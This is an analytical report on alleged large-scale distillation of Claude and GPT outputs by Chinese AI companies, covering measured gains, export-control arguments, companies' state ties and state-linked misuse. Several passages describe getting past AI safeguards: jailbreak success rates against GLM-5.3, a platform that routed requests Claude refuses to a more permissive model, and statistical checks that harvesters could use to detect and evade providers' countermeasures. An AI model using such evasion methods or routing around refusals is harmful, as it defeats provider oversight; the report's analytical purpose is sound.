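Finding traces of Claude in a model would not show how much Claude improved it (step 4). To measure that directly, researchers would train the same model with and without the teacher model's data and compare the results, which they can do with small models.

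Rawat and colleagues trained small open-weight models on about 1,000 examples each. The table shows scores on MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, before and after training on reasoning traces from GPT-OSS-120B. The ranges cover two sets of training problems.

| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 32.6% | 39.8–40.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 39.8% | 51.0–53.4% |
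| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 23.6% | 27.6–29.4% |

These gains are large for so few examples, but the researchers kept only students that improved on both mathematics tests. They dropped five of the 24, including all four versions of Llama 3.2 that had trained on reasoning traces from GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B. Llama 3.2 was the only student whose developer had already trained it to follow instructions, so it may have had less to learn from those traces. But it improved a lot when it trained on ordinary answers from a larger Llama model.

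*TextSeal* (2026) reports gains of 10 to 15% on a set of school-level word problems for student models trained on a stronger model's traces. It lists Qwen2.5-3B's starting score as 64.5%. Rawat and colleagues measured 75.8% for the same model on the same kind of problems, a difference about as large as the reported gains. Scores depend on details such as how researchers phrase the questions, so comparisons are reliable only within one experiment.

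The results of these experiments can't be extrapolated to Kimi K3 or Qwen 3.7. A weak model learns a lot from a much stronger one, but a model nearly as strong as its teacher has less to learn. On the other hand, the alleged campaigns collected millions of exchanges, not a thousand, and the companies could choose the ones that addressed their models' weaknesses.

Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested. That comparison is vague, because the campaigns in the same report range from 400,000 exchanges to 151 million. Anthropic doesn't say which student model it used, how well that model performed beforehand or how much it improved. It could publish those details without helping harvesters much, and they would be better evidence on step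 4 than anything now public.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote that distillation is the core of the six companies' development and gives them "significantly shorter" development timelines and lower training costs, but did not say how much shorter or lower. Seven months earlier, in February, Anthropic told Fox News that it could not precisely quantify how much the Chinese laboratories had improved their models, although Jacob Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial".

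The agencies may have learned more by September. A source inside Moonshot, for instance, might know how its models performed with and without Claude's data. But the evidence the agencies cited was the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which Anthropic could see at least as well in its own logs.

Benchmarks show how fast Chinese models have caught up but not why. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants to protect the American lead, gives approximate scores in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had widened to about 9 points. A later comparison puts Kimi K3 five points behind Claude Fable 5. SCSP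 acknowledges that such figures cannot show how much of the progress came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

The dates count against the strongest version of the agencies' claim. Chinese models did most of their catching up before 2025, but the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, and the large counts that Anthropic has published with dates are all from 2026. The gap widened in 2025, when the agencies say several of these companies were harvesting. But earlier harvesting may have gone unnoticed, and nobody knows how wide the gap would be without distillation. It might have grown to 15 points instead of 9.

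Other explanations for the models' gains have some merit. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited DeepSeek with genuine engineering innovations and described V3's low cost as roughly what the industry's usual progress would predict. He took no position there on the reports of distillation. Moonshot and two of Reuters' sources have also pointed to factors other than distillation. Distillation also requires a capable base model, which takes computing power, data and skilled engineers to build.

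Klein makes a narrower case for the importance of distillation than the agencies do. He told Fox News that reinforcement learning increasingly determines who leads in AI, and that distillation lets a company take the results of that training without repeating the work. This is plausible for programming and long tasks, where reinforcement learning is expensive and good solutions are valuable. It implies that harvesting may save Chinese companies much of one costly stage of training, but not that their models consist mainly of copied answers. The public evidence supports this narrower claim better than the claim that distillation is the core.

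### Does harvesting strengthen the case for chip controls?

Some people took R1 as proof that US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China had failed. Anthropic disagreed in February 2026, arguing that Chinese progress depended partly on capabilities taken from American models and that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. By this reasoning, chip controls would limit both ordinary model training and distillation.

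If much of R1's ability came from o1, then R1 is weaker evidence of what Chinese companies can do on their own with the chips they have. But nobody has measured how much of it did.

The claim that distillation requires many chips is weaker. The provider's chips generate the answers, and training on them takes little computing compared with building a model. If the 190 million or so exchanges in Anthropic's September report were as long as Lantern's, they would contain about 285 billion tokens. Training a model the size of V3 once on all of those tokens would take about 2% as much computing as V3's original training. Chips still matter, because reinforcement learning afterwards can take much more computing, as can serving the finished model to customers, but harvesting is mostly a way to manage with fewer chips.

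The two claims are in tension, because the more Chinese progress comes from distillation, the less it depends on chips and the less chip controls alone can slow it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that Anthropic described the fraudulent accounts as undermining export controls. The natural remedy is better control over who can use American models. One can still argue for controlling both chips and model access, since a company that loses access to Claude needs more chips to replace what it was getting. This is roughly Klein's position. He said that chips "very much matter" but that policymakers should think about the problem as a whole.

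Another objection is that Anthropic gains from the policy it recommends. It competes with Chinese companies whose models are often much cheaper, and chip shortages hold those companies back. Amodei had replied to this kind of criticism in his January 2025 essay. He wrote that the purpose of export controls was to keep democracies ahead of the Chinese government in a technology with military uses, not to avoid competition, and that American companies still had to build better models.

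The reply explains Anthropic's motives, but readers can't verify them. The company's record on chip controls is more informative. Amodei called for controls when he was crediting DeepSeek's engineers, and Anthropic still called for them a year later when it was blaming distillation. The company evidently didn't need the distillation findings to reach its position, so it had less reason to invent them. For the same reason, its support for controls is weak evidence of how much distillation matters. Anthropic also weakened its case in February by admitting to Fox News that it couldn't precisely measure the gains and had no evidence that the Chinese government had directly coordinated the campaigns.

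Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg points out that the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement has no bearing on whether Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers or on how much Kimi improved, though it may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves.

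The Chinese companies' progress in 2027 may provide better evidence. If the fall in harvesting that Anthropic reported in October lasts, and Claude's reasoning was essential to these companies, their models should start to fall behind that year, once they've used up the data they already have. But the American rule on overseas data centres could slow them at the same time, so it will be hard to tell whether the rule or the fall in harvesting was responsible.

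## Are accounts used to test or grade rival models?

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude to grade answers, and that Zhipu's staff also chose between American models according to how weak their safeguards were. The protections that Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened in autumn 2026 mainly hide their models' reasoning, which a company doesn't need if it only wants Claude to grade its own model's answers.

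The word "benchmarking" covers three different uses of an account. A company can put the same questions to Claude and to its own model and compare the scores. It can have Claude grade answers from the company's model. Or it can test several models to find out which has the weakest safeguards. Each of these can be ordinary research or part of a harvesting campaign.

### Comparing scores with a rival's

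AI companies routinely publish their models' scores next to those of competitors. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, for example, compares the model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer can run the rival model or copy scores others have published, so a comparison alone is not evidence of anything covert.

American companies test Chinese models too. Anthropic ran Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can find working attacks on Google's Chrome browser. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Anthropic's Mythos in 56. Anthropic didn't need an account with Zhipu, because anyone can download GLM-5.3. Zhipu would have to break Anthropic's regional restrictions to run the same test on Claude.

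In August 2025, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for OpenAI, another American company and a competitor. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on programming, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5.

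TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* quotes the rule Anthropic relied on, which bars customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's approval. The wording leaves some doubt about whether testing is allowed, since one reason to test a competitor's model is to build a better one. But Anthropic said OpenAI could still use the API for benchmarking and safety tests, which it called standard industry practice.

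### Having Claude mark the answers

Many researchers use models to grade answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* calls such models "autograders". DeepSeek disclosed in its V3 report that it used GPT-4 Turbo to judge V3's answers on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, which their designers had set up to be graded this way.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had sent Claude grading tasks with a rubric, and that these tasks made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic did not say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were grading tasks.

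Anthropic could not normally see whether DeepSeek then trained on the grades, so the term "reward model" is partly an interpretation. The pattern of requests might support it, because reinforcement learning produces a steady stream of new answers, often several to the same question, while a test usually repeats a fixed set of questions. Anthropic did not say whether it saw such a stream.

The evidence of a training purpose is stronger for Zhipu. Anthropic reported in September that Zhipu had Claude judge its models' answers and score and filter training data. Filtering is part of training rather than a test of a finished model, because Claude's scores determine what the next model learns from. If Zhipu's own model writes 100,000 examples and Claude picks the best 10,000, Claude shapes the training without writing any of the text. Claude also wrote tasks for Zhipu, supplied solutions and helped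 set up tests.

While turning its customers' saved sessions into training data, Xiaomi had Claude judge "certain answers". Anthropic says this data was for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it gives no rubric, number of grades or description of the answers.

Zhipu also had Claude Opus 4.6 grade another American company's model on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where a player normally proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Anthropic does not say what Claude was grading for. A simple program can check for the text, so Zhipu probably wanted Claude for something else, such as choosing the best explained of several successful solutions. Such grading is hard for a provider to recognise as distillation, because a computer security teacher might also ask Claude to review students' solutions.

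### How a grade becomes a training signal

Suppose a fictional company, Lantern, has its model answer one programming question four times. Lantern then sends the answers to Claude with a rubric that gives up to 5 points for finding the bug, 3 for a working fix and 2 for a clear explanation.

| Answer | Claude's score | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 |
| B | 7 | +1 |
| C | 5 | −1 |
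| D | 3 | −3 |

The average is 6. If last month's version of the model averaged 5 on the same question, this test has shown Lantern that the new version is probably better. Lantern can also feed the last column into a training program, which makes answers like A and B more likely and answers like C and D less likely. Claude receives the same requests in both cases. Lantern may also run a test in March and decide in June to train on the saved scores.

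A test can influence a model without any such training. For example, Lantern might build ten versions and release the one that Claude scores highest. The influence is much smaller than in training, because Lantern uses Claude's grades for only one choice among ten, while training can use thousands of separate judgements.

Lantern can also train a grader of its own. It shows Claude 20,000 pairs of answers and asks which answer in each pair is better. It then trains a small model to give every answer a score r, so that the following formula predicts Claude's choices as well as possible:

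$$P(\text{Claude prefers A to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the small model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula predicts a 73% chance that Claude will prefer A. Once the predictions are good enough, Lantern can use the small model to grade five million answers on its own computers. The provider's logs contain only the original 20,000 comparisons, which is not a large number compared with the campaigns Anthropic has reported.

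OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, lists a model's "judgments about which answers are better and why" among the things another model can learn from. For training, the reasons can be more useful than the score. The Frontier Model Forum warns that harvesters ask a model to explain its full marking method, including how it spots errors and how much weight it gives to each. They may also submit reasoning and ask the model to criticise and improve it. The Forum acknowledges that people also use all these methods for harmless purposes. A teacher who has Claude mark essays, for example, would want to know why one got a 6.

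Grades are output, just as essays are, so a company that trains a competing model on GPT's grades would seem to break OpenAI's terms even if it never copies a sentence.

### Looking for the weakest safeguards

Companies also test one another's safeguards openly. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, including attempts to bypass their restrictions, and published the results. Anthropic later did the same to GLM-5.3 uninvited. Tom's Hardware reports that a deceptive role-play prompt got past the model's safeguards 64% of the time, and writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time.

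Zhipu's staff allegedly gave up on Claude Fable and turned to models they considered less well protected, looking for weak safeguards to exploit. Calling this "benchmarking" overstates it, because Anthropic does not describe a study in which Zhipu sent the same prompts to every provider and counted the refusals.

Anthropic's report describes a more systematic example, though it does not involve distillation. The platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developers extended this system and added an automatic test for it. The test sent the platform prompts that Claude normally rejects and failed if any reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers had described the work as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

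Harvesters may also choose a provider by how well it protects hidden reasoning. In autumn 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the report's anonymous sources said the companies turned to OpenAI because of Anthropic's tighter protections and because they considered OpenAI's API defences looser. None of DeepSeek, Moonshot or OpenAI had confirmed the story.

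OpenAI's own tests make the story more plausible. Automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that OpenAI's models had produced earlier in a conversation. On average, they succeeded in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Astra was evidently vulnerable at the time of the alleged campaigns, though the tests cannot show who exploited this. If the sources are right, some of the 90 to 99% fall in harvesting that Anthropic reported in October happened because harvesters moved to another provider.

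### Testing for altered answers

Harvesters also have a reason to test the answers they receive. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", but did not say how the frameworks work or which companies use them.

A simple version would use a fixed set of questions with known answers. Lantern could send 200 of them through each pool of accounts every morning. If Claude usually gets about 180 right and one pool suddenly scores 160, chance is a very unlikely explanation. With a normal success rate of 90%, the standard deviation (the typical size of random variation) is

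$$\sqrt{200\times 0.9\times 0.1}\approx 4.2$$

so a drop of 20 is almost five standard deviations. Lantern would stop collecting from that pool and switch to another.

Such a test would probably detect one measure the agencies recommend, secretly moving suspected harvesters to a less capable model. It would miss two others reported by Help Net Security, which are reaching correct answers by different lines of reasoning and making the style inconsistent. Neither changes the number of correct answers, so Lantern would have to compare the reasoning itself or train a small model on the answers and see whether it improved.

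Anyone who buys access from a reseller also has good reason to check the answers, because some resellers secretly swap models. A company that runs quality checks may therefore be worried about its supplier and not about Anthropic. The agencies may have evidence that the checks were meant to detect countermeasures, but they did not publish it.

Altered answers can also spoil honest tests. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that automatic rules can easily mistake benchmarking for distillation. The agencies advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's answers, but a provider can only tell the evaluators it knows about. An independent tester whom Anthropic wrongly flagged could then publish a score that is too low for Claude. A Chinese company that tests Claude through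 a reseller could also get altered answers, and its comparison would then overstate how well its own model performs against Claude.

### The anti-torpedo "benchmark"

Anthropic's September report also uses the word "benchmark" for a comparison of weapons, not a test of AI. A user in China, whom Anthropic associates with a defence manufacturer, had Claude "benchmark" an anti-torpedo system against American anti-torpedo and anti-submarine programmes. Claude gathered and organised public information for the comparison.

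Hindustan Times repeated the wording in an article that also mentions the system's intended user, the People's Liberation Army Navy. Anthropic did not report that the Chinese navy tests its AI models against Claude, though a reader could easily conclude this from the article. The same user had Claude play a hostile expert and criticise each draft of a proposal for the system, then rewrote the proposal in response. Claude was judging a document there, not a model, and Anthropic does not report that anyone trained a model on the criticism.

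## Are the accused companies' models state AI systems?

The anti-torpedo system is a state project, though its proposers consulted an American model. The accusations against Chinese AI companies concern the companies' own models, possibly trained on Claude's answers. Whether such a model can usefully be said to belong to the Chinese state depends on the company and on which ties to the state one counts.

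### What would make a model the state's?

The best evidence would be that the state directed the company's work. If a ministry ordered Moonshot to harvest Claude's answers, Moonshot would be acting for the state no matter who owned its shares. State ownership matters when it lets officials choose managers or set priorities, which a small stake often doesn't. A contract with an army or a police force shows that a company knowingly works for it, at least on the product it sells. Public funding and a legal duty to help the security services are weaker evidence, since a company can have both and still make its own decisions.

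Use by officials is the weakest evidence that a model is a state AI system. In February 2026, Fox News noted that the US military had reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing at the time over the terms of military use, which would make little sense if Claude were a government model. Recorded Future (2025), a company that studies security threats, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely adapted models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba for intelligence work. It judged the same of models from Meta and OpenAI, so if use were enough, Meta's models would also count as Chinese military AI.

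A state AI system can contain a commercial model. When an army installs a DeepSeek model in software for commanding drones, the software is a state AI system, but the model is still a commercial product, and DeepSeek may not know about the drones.

### Who owns and funds the companies?

None of the eight companies that the agencies and Anthropic accused is a state-owned enterprise. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, another of the accused companies.

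Evidence of state funding is easier to find. Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University, took investments from state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in early 2025. State-owned investors in Shanghai have invested in StepFun, and state-backed funds bought shares when SenseTime went public in 2021. But Chinese cities compete for promising start-ups much as cities elsewhere compete for factories. The investments show that officials favour these companies, but they don't establish who decides what the models are trained on.

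Personal contact with leaders is even weaker evidence that a company's models are state AI systems. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* notes that Liang met Xi Jinping at a symposium in February 2025. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, also attended, as did the heads of companies that have nothing to do with language models.

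### The legal duty to help

A 2017 Chinese law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse when the Communist Party asks. John Moolenaar made the same argument about Alibaba in a statement on the website of the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2025). He said the company had "no choice" but to give up customers' data and information about security flaws, and cited what had happened to Jack Ma.

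The law is a good reason to keep secrets off Chinese companies' servers, but it's poor evidence about distillation. It covers all Chinese businesses, not just AI companies like DeepSeek, and a duty to help on request doesn't show that anyone made a request. Remler also acknowledges that practical obstacles slow the army's adoption of civilian technology, which would be odd if officials could simply order it.

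### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that China's AI sector had turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". They did not allege that the government ordered it. On the scale US intelligence analysts normally use, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, but the agencies did not say whether they used that scale here.

Chinese officials are almost certainly at least somewhat aware of the harvesting by now. David Sacks publicly accused DeepSeek in January 2025, and by July 2026 American officials were raising the subject with Chinese regulators in person. The claim that officials knew would be more informative if it meant they had learned of the harvesting from the companies before the accusations became public, but the agencies didn't say what officials knew or when.

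Chinese regulators had ways to find out where DeepSeek's training examples came from. According to Remler, China's rules give the authorities access to developers' training data and model parameters, and developers must submit documentation and pass a security assessment before offering a product to the public. This makes it plausible that regulators knew early on, but it doesn't show that they ever asked DeepSeek about the examples.

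Some press accounts attributed the companies' distillation to China itself. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' model development, but CyberScoop reported this as a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy". Defense One's headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), also blamed the country, although the article named the companies.

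Anthropic's statement that it had no evidence of direct government coordination comes from the February article by Fox News, which obtained the company's report before publication. The article paraphrases the statement without quoting it. The word "directly" does not rule out government tolerance or informal encouragement, and Fox added that the resellers operate openly in China. A provider's logs would also rarely contain a ministry's instructions, so finding none is only weak evidence that none existed. Still, the admission is believable because it weakened Anthropic's own case for tougher measures.

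The same article misstates Google's findings. It reports that Google blamed "state-aligned actors" as well as private companies for the attempts to copy Gemini, but Google had attributed them to private companies and researchers.

### DeepSeek and the army

The most direct accusation of state ties is against DeepSeek. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls* quotes a senior State Department official who told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had "willingly provided" help to China's armed forces and spy agencies and would probably continue to. The official said this support went beyond access to DeepSeek's open models. If the official is right, DeepSeek meets step 5, that the developer acts for or with a state.

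The public has to take the official's word for most of the accusation. Arise News' *DeepSeek Supported China’s Military and Bypassed Export Controls, Says US Official* reports that the official spoke anonymously. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the official also alleged that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies, but declined to give details of them. The claim that PLA procurement records mention DeepSeek more than 150 times, reported in TVB News' *US official* (2025), is easier to check. But an army can name a product in a tender without asking its maker, so these mentions do not show that DeepSeek willingly helped the military.

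The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 study found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the biggest army contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computing equipment based mainly on Huawei's chips and builds DeepSeek's model into its own product. The study does not describe DeepSeek as a party to any of the contracts.

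The army's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means 60, about one notice in 75,000 mentioned DeepSeek. This low ratio doesn't show that the army's use of DeepSeek is negligible, because most of what an army buys has nothing to do with AI, and it presumably doesn't advertise its most secret projects. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that pointed to DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

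The Jamestown Foundation also found disagreement inside the military. Experts at an artillery academy complained that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively and that R1 was too large for small drones. They reportedly considered V3 more compact, but the two models are the same size because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model. Either the experts or the study's summary of their work is mistaken. This error is a reason for caution about the more flattering claims in these military papers, such as a 40% energy saving in training compared with models like GPT-4.

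Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have read far more of the army's paperwork. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes several requests from 2025. One unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. Another, in Anhui Province, wanted a hacker training ground that could work with DeepSeek and other large models. In other documents, the army asked for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

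McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the army "is deploying those models", but the requests they cite show only what units wanted, not whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked. They acknowledge that public documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the army has adopted. They say that, to their knowledge, China's leading commercial laboratories, not the government, develop the country's most capable models. They mention reports that DeepSeek distilled American models but do not investigate them.

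The army's interest in AI also predates DeepSeek's fame. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, examines thousands of army requests from 2023 and 2024, all made before R1 came out. A private company's work for the army also doesn't prove that the state pushed it to take part. A separate CSET analysis of army contracts found that newer private firms played a substantial role alongside state-owned ones, but could not establish whether Beijing's policy of merging civilian and military technology was the reason.

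### Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

The US government has made a more formal case against Alibaba. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added it to the 1260H list of companies it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 17 new parent companies and 48 subsidiaries in that update. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that the law covers indirect as well as direct ties to China's military, so a company can qualify without having sold anything to it.

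The Pentagon determined that Alibaba was "indirectly affiliated with" the commission that supervises state-owned firms and affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. From this it concluded that Alibaba contributes to China's defence industry. Both agencies are civilian, and the summary of these reasons doesn't mention Qwen or harvesting. The ministry regulates China's technology industry and deals with every large company in it, so the strength of the Pentagon's case depends on what "affiliated" means.

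Alibaba replied in its lawsuit that it is governed by an independent board whose members have no military affiliation, and that its products are not built for weapons, defence or intelligence (Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026)). In July, the Pentagon produced the record behind its decision, but the judge had not ruled on the listing itself when she suspended the related lobbying rule in October.

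Courts have differed on whether the Pentagon had adequate evidence for listing other companies. In August 2026, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In 2025, a judge upheld the listing of the sensor maker Hesai. A company's place on the list therefore shows what the Pentagon has concluded, but doesn't establish that the evidence is adequate.

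An older allegation against Alibaba is more serious and has less support. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo claiming that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against American targets and handed over customers' data. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called the report "completely false", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US*. Bloomberg Government's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) adds that the memo did not specify the targets. If true, the claims would show that Alibaba's business serves the state, but they would not show that the PLA uses a Qwen model trained on Claude's answers.

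### The other six companies

SenseTime has the clearest history of government work. It became known for facial recognition, which it sold to Chinese police forces and city governments. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime denied any part in that surveillance. But Anthropic did not identify the model that SenseTime was training with Claude's help, so outsiders cannot tell whether the police have it.

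The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the same list in January 2025, saying that its AI research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The listing, the state-backed investments and Recorded Future's finding that the army had very likely adapted Zhipu's models make the company's ties to the state among the better supported of the eight. None of this shows that anyone in government asked Zhipu to collect Claude's reasoning.

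Xiaomi, by contrast, successfully challenged its place on an earlier Pentagon list of military companies. The Pentagon added it in January 2021, relying partly on an official award to its founder, Lei Jun, as an entrepreneur and on its investments in 5G and AI. In March a judge suspended the decision for lack of "substantial evidence" of ties to the army, and in May the Pentagon removed the company (NOQ Report's *Chinese Military Firms Challenge Pentagon to Reverse Trump’s Investment Ban* (2021)). The ruling covers only the evidence available in 2021, before Xiaomi had released a MiMo model.

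The public case that Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun have state ties rests mainly on the law that binds every Chinese company, the agencies' phrase about awareness and, for StepFun, public investment. A company's absence from an American blacklist doesn't prove it has no state ties, because diplomacy and administrative delay also affect the lists. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that the Commerce Department added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, then added none for at least eight months from October 2025. Members of Congress urged the Pentagon to put DeepSeek on this year's 1260H list, according to The Wire China, apparently without success.

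### State users who reached Claude without knowing it

Some people who work for states do use these companies' chatbots. Anthropic could see a few of these users because Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing customers' requests to Claude.

One Kimi user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the PLA, loaded data about a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Some of the cameras stood outside army facilities, a large state-owned company, and institutes affiliated with China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military electronics. Anthropic did not explain why it linked the user to the PLA. The camera locations are consistent with that link, but a police force or a contractor that guards such sites might have the same footage.

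DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a city's police. The engineers had made a tool that uses national ID numbers to compare citizens' movements with police records. DeepSeek also forwarded requests from an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. Those requests exposed working login details for a Russian government database.

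These people wanted answers and received Claude's, but Anthropic does not report that any of them trained a model on those answers. The police tool may contain code that Claude wrote, which would be a real contribution to surveillance, but writing a program for the police is not training their AI. If anyone trained on these exchanges, it was Moonshot or DeepSeek, which saved some of the conversations they relayed. In that case a state user would have supplied training data to a company, whereas people fear that companies are supplying it to states.

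The relays are also some evidence against close state control. A government directing the harvesting would be unlikely to let Moonshot send the army's surveillance data to a company in San Francisco. Officials might have approved of harvesting in general without knowing about the relays, but in that case they were not supervising it closely.

### Does open release make control irrelevant?

An army can use a model without owning, directing or paying its developer. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) points out that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. By March 2026, the site Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. An army can run such a model on its own computers, even without an internet connection.

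Step 5 therefore matters more for assigning blame than for assessing the danger. If Alibaba puts what it learned from Claude into a model it publishes, the PLA can benefit even if nobody at Alibaba has ever spoken to an officer. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can feed American capabilities into military systems, and this warning is more convincing when it rests on published models than when it rests on state control of the laboratories.

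However, the PLA can also download American open-weight models, and it would have capable Chinese ones even without harvesting. Harvesting adds only the part of a model's ability that came from Claude or GPT, which nobody has measured. The requests for DeepSeek models that McFaul and Bresnick date are from March to August 2025, so the versions then available cannot have been trained on any of the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July 2026. A unit that has updated its software since then might have a model that was.

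One of those requests shows how complicated a military model's origins can be. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the US does not allow China to buy, for research using Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B". The second name probably refers to a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, after training Meta's Llama on answers from R1. If so, the army did want a distilled model, but it was an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers. That model could have learned from ChatGPT only through R1, and DeepSeek denies having trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning.

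## Have armies and security services used accounts to build their own AI?

An army could train its own model on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers instead of waiting for Alibaba or DeepSeek to publish one. Its researchers could get accounts through a reseller, collect the answers and train the model themselves, or the army could pay a contractor to do it. One organisation would then be responsible for every step, from getting the accounts to using the model for military purposes.

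There is little public evidence that armies and security services have used accounts to build their own AI. Providers have caught many people working for states, but most of them wanted reports, translations or computer code. Some built software containing an AI model, but the model came from elsewhere or its origin is unknown. The closest matches to the strict claim are a surveillance company's "training corpus", about which almost nothing is public, and a few research papers by Chinese military authors.

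### What state-linked users did with Claude

The table sorts the main cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report by what the users did. Anthropic stated its level of confidence in only some of its attributions.

| Kind of use | What the users did | Who they were, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Profiled and tried to recruit people in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) |
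| Ordinary work | Compiled dossiers on religious leaders across Asia | An intelligence operation aligned with China's government (no level given) |
| Ordinary work | Monitored petitioners and dissidents | A Chinese city's cyber police, a police academy student and a state security bureau (no level given) |
| Ordinary work | Wrote briefings on dissidents and foreign news | A contractor with Chinese government clients (medium confidence) |
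| Ordinary work | Programmed surveillance tools | Two units associated with Iranian paramilitary security bodies (high confidence) |
| Ordinary work | Hacked Ukrainian and other European targets | A group consistent with Russian state espionage (no level given) |
| Software containing AI | Wrote planning software for suppressing air defences | A Chinese defence researcher with links to a PLA academy (no level given) |
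| Software containing AI | Programmed a drone swarm | Russian freelancers, not a state body (no level given) |
| Software containing AI | Designed a national phone surveillance platform | A consultant for Mali's intelligence service ("likely") |
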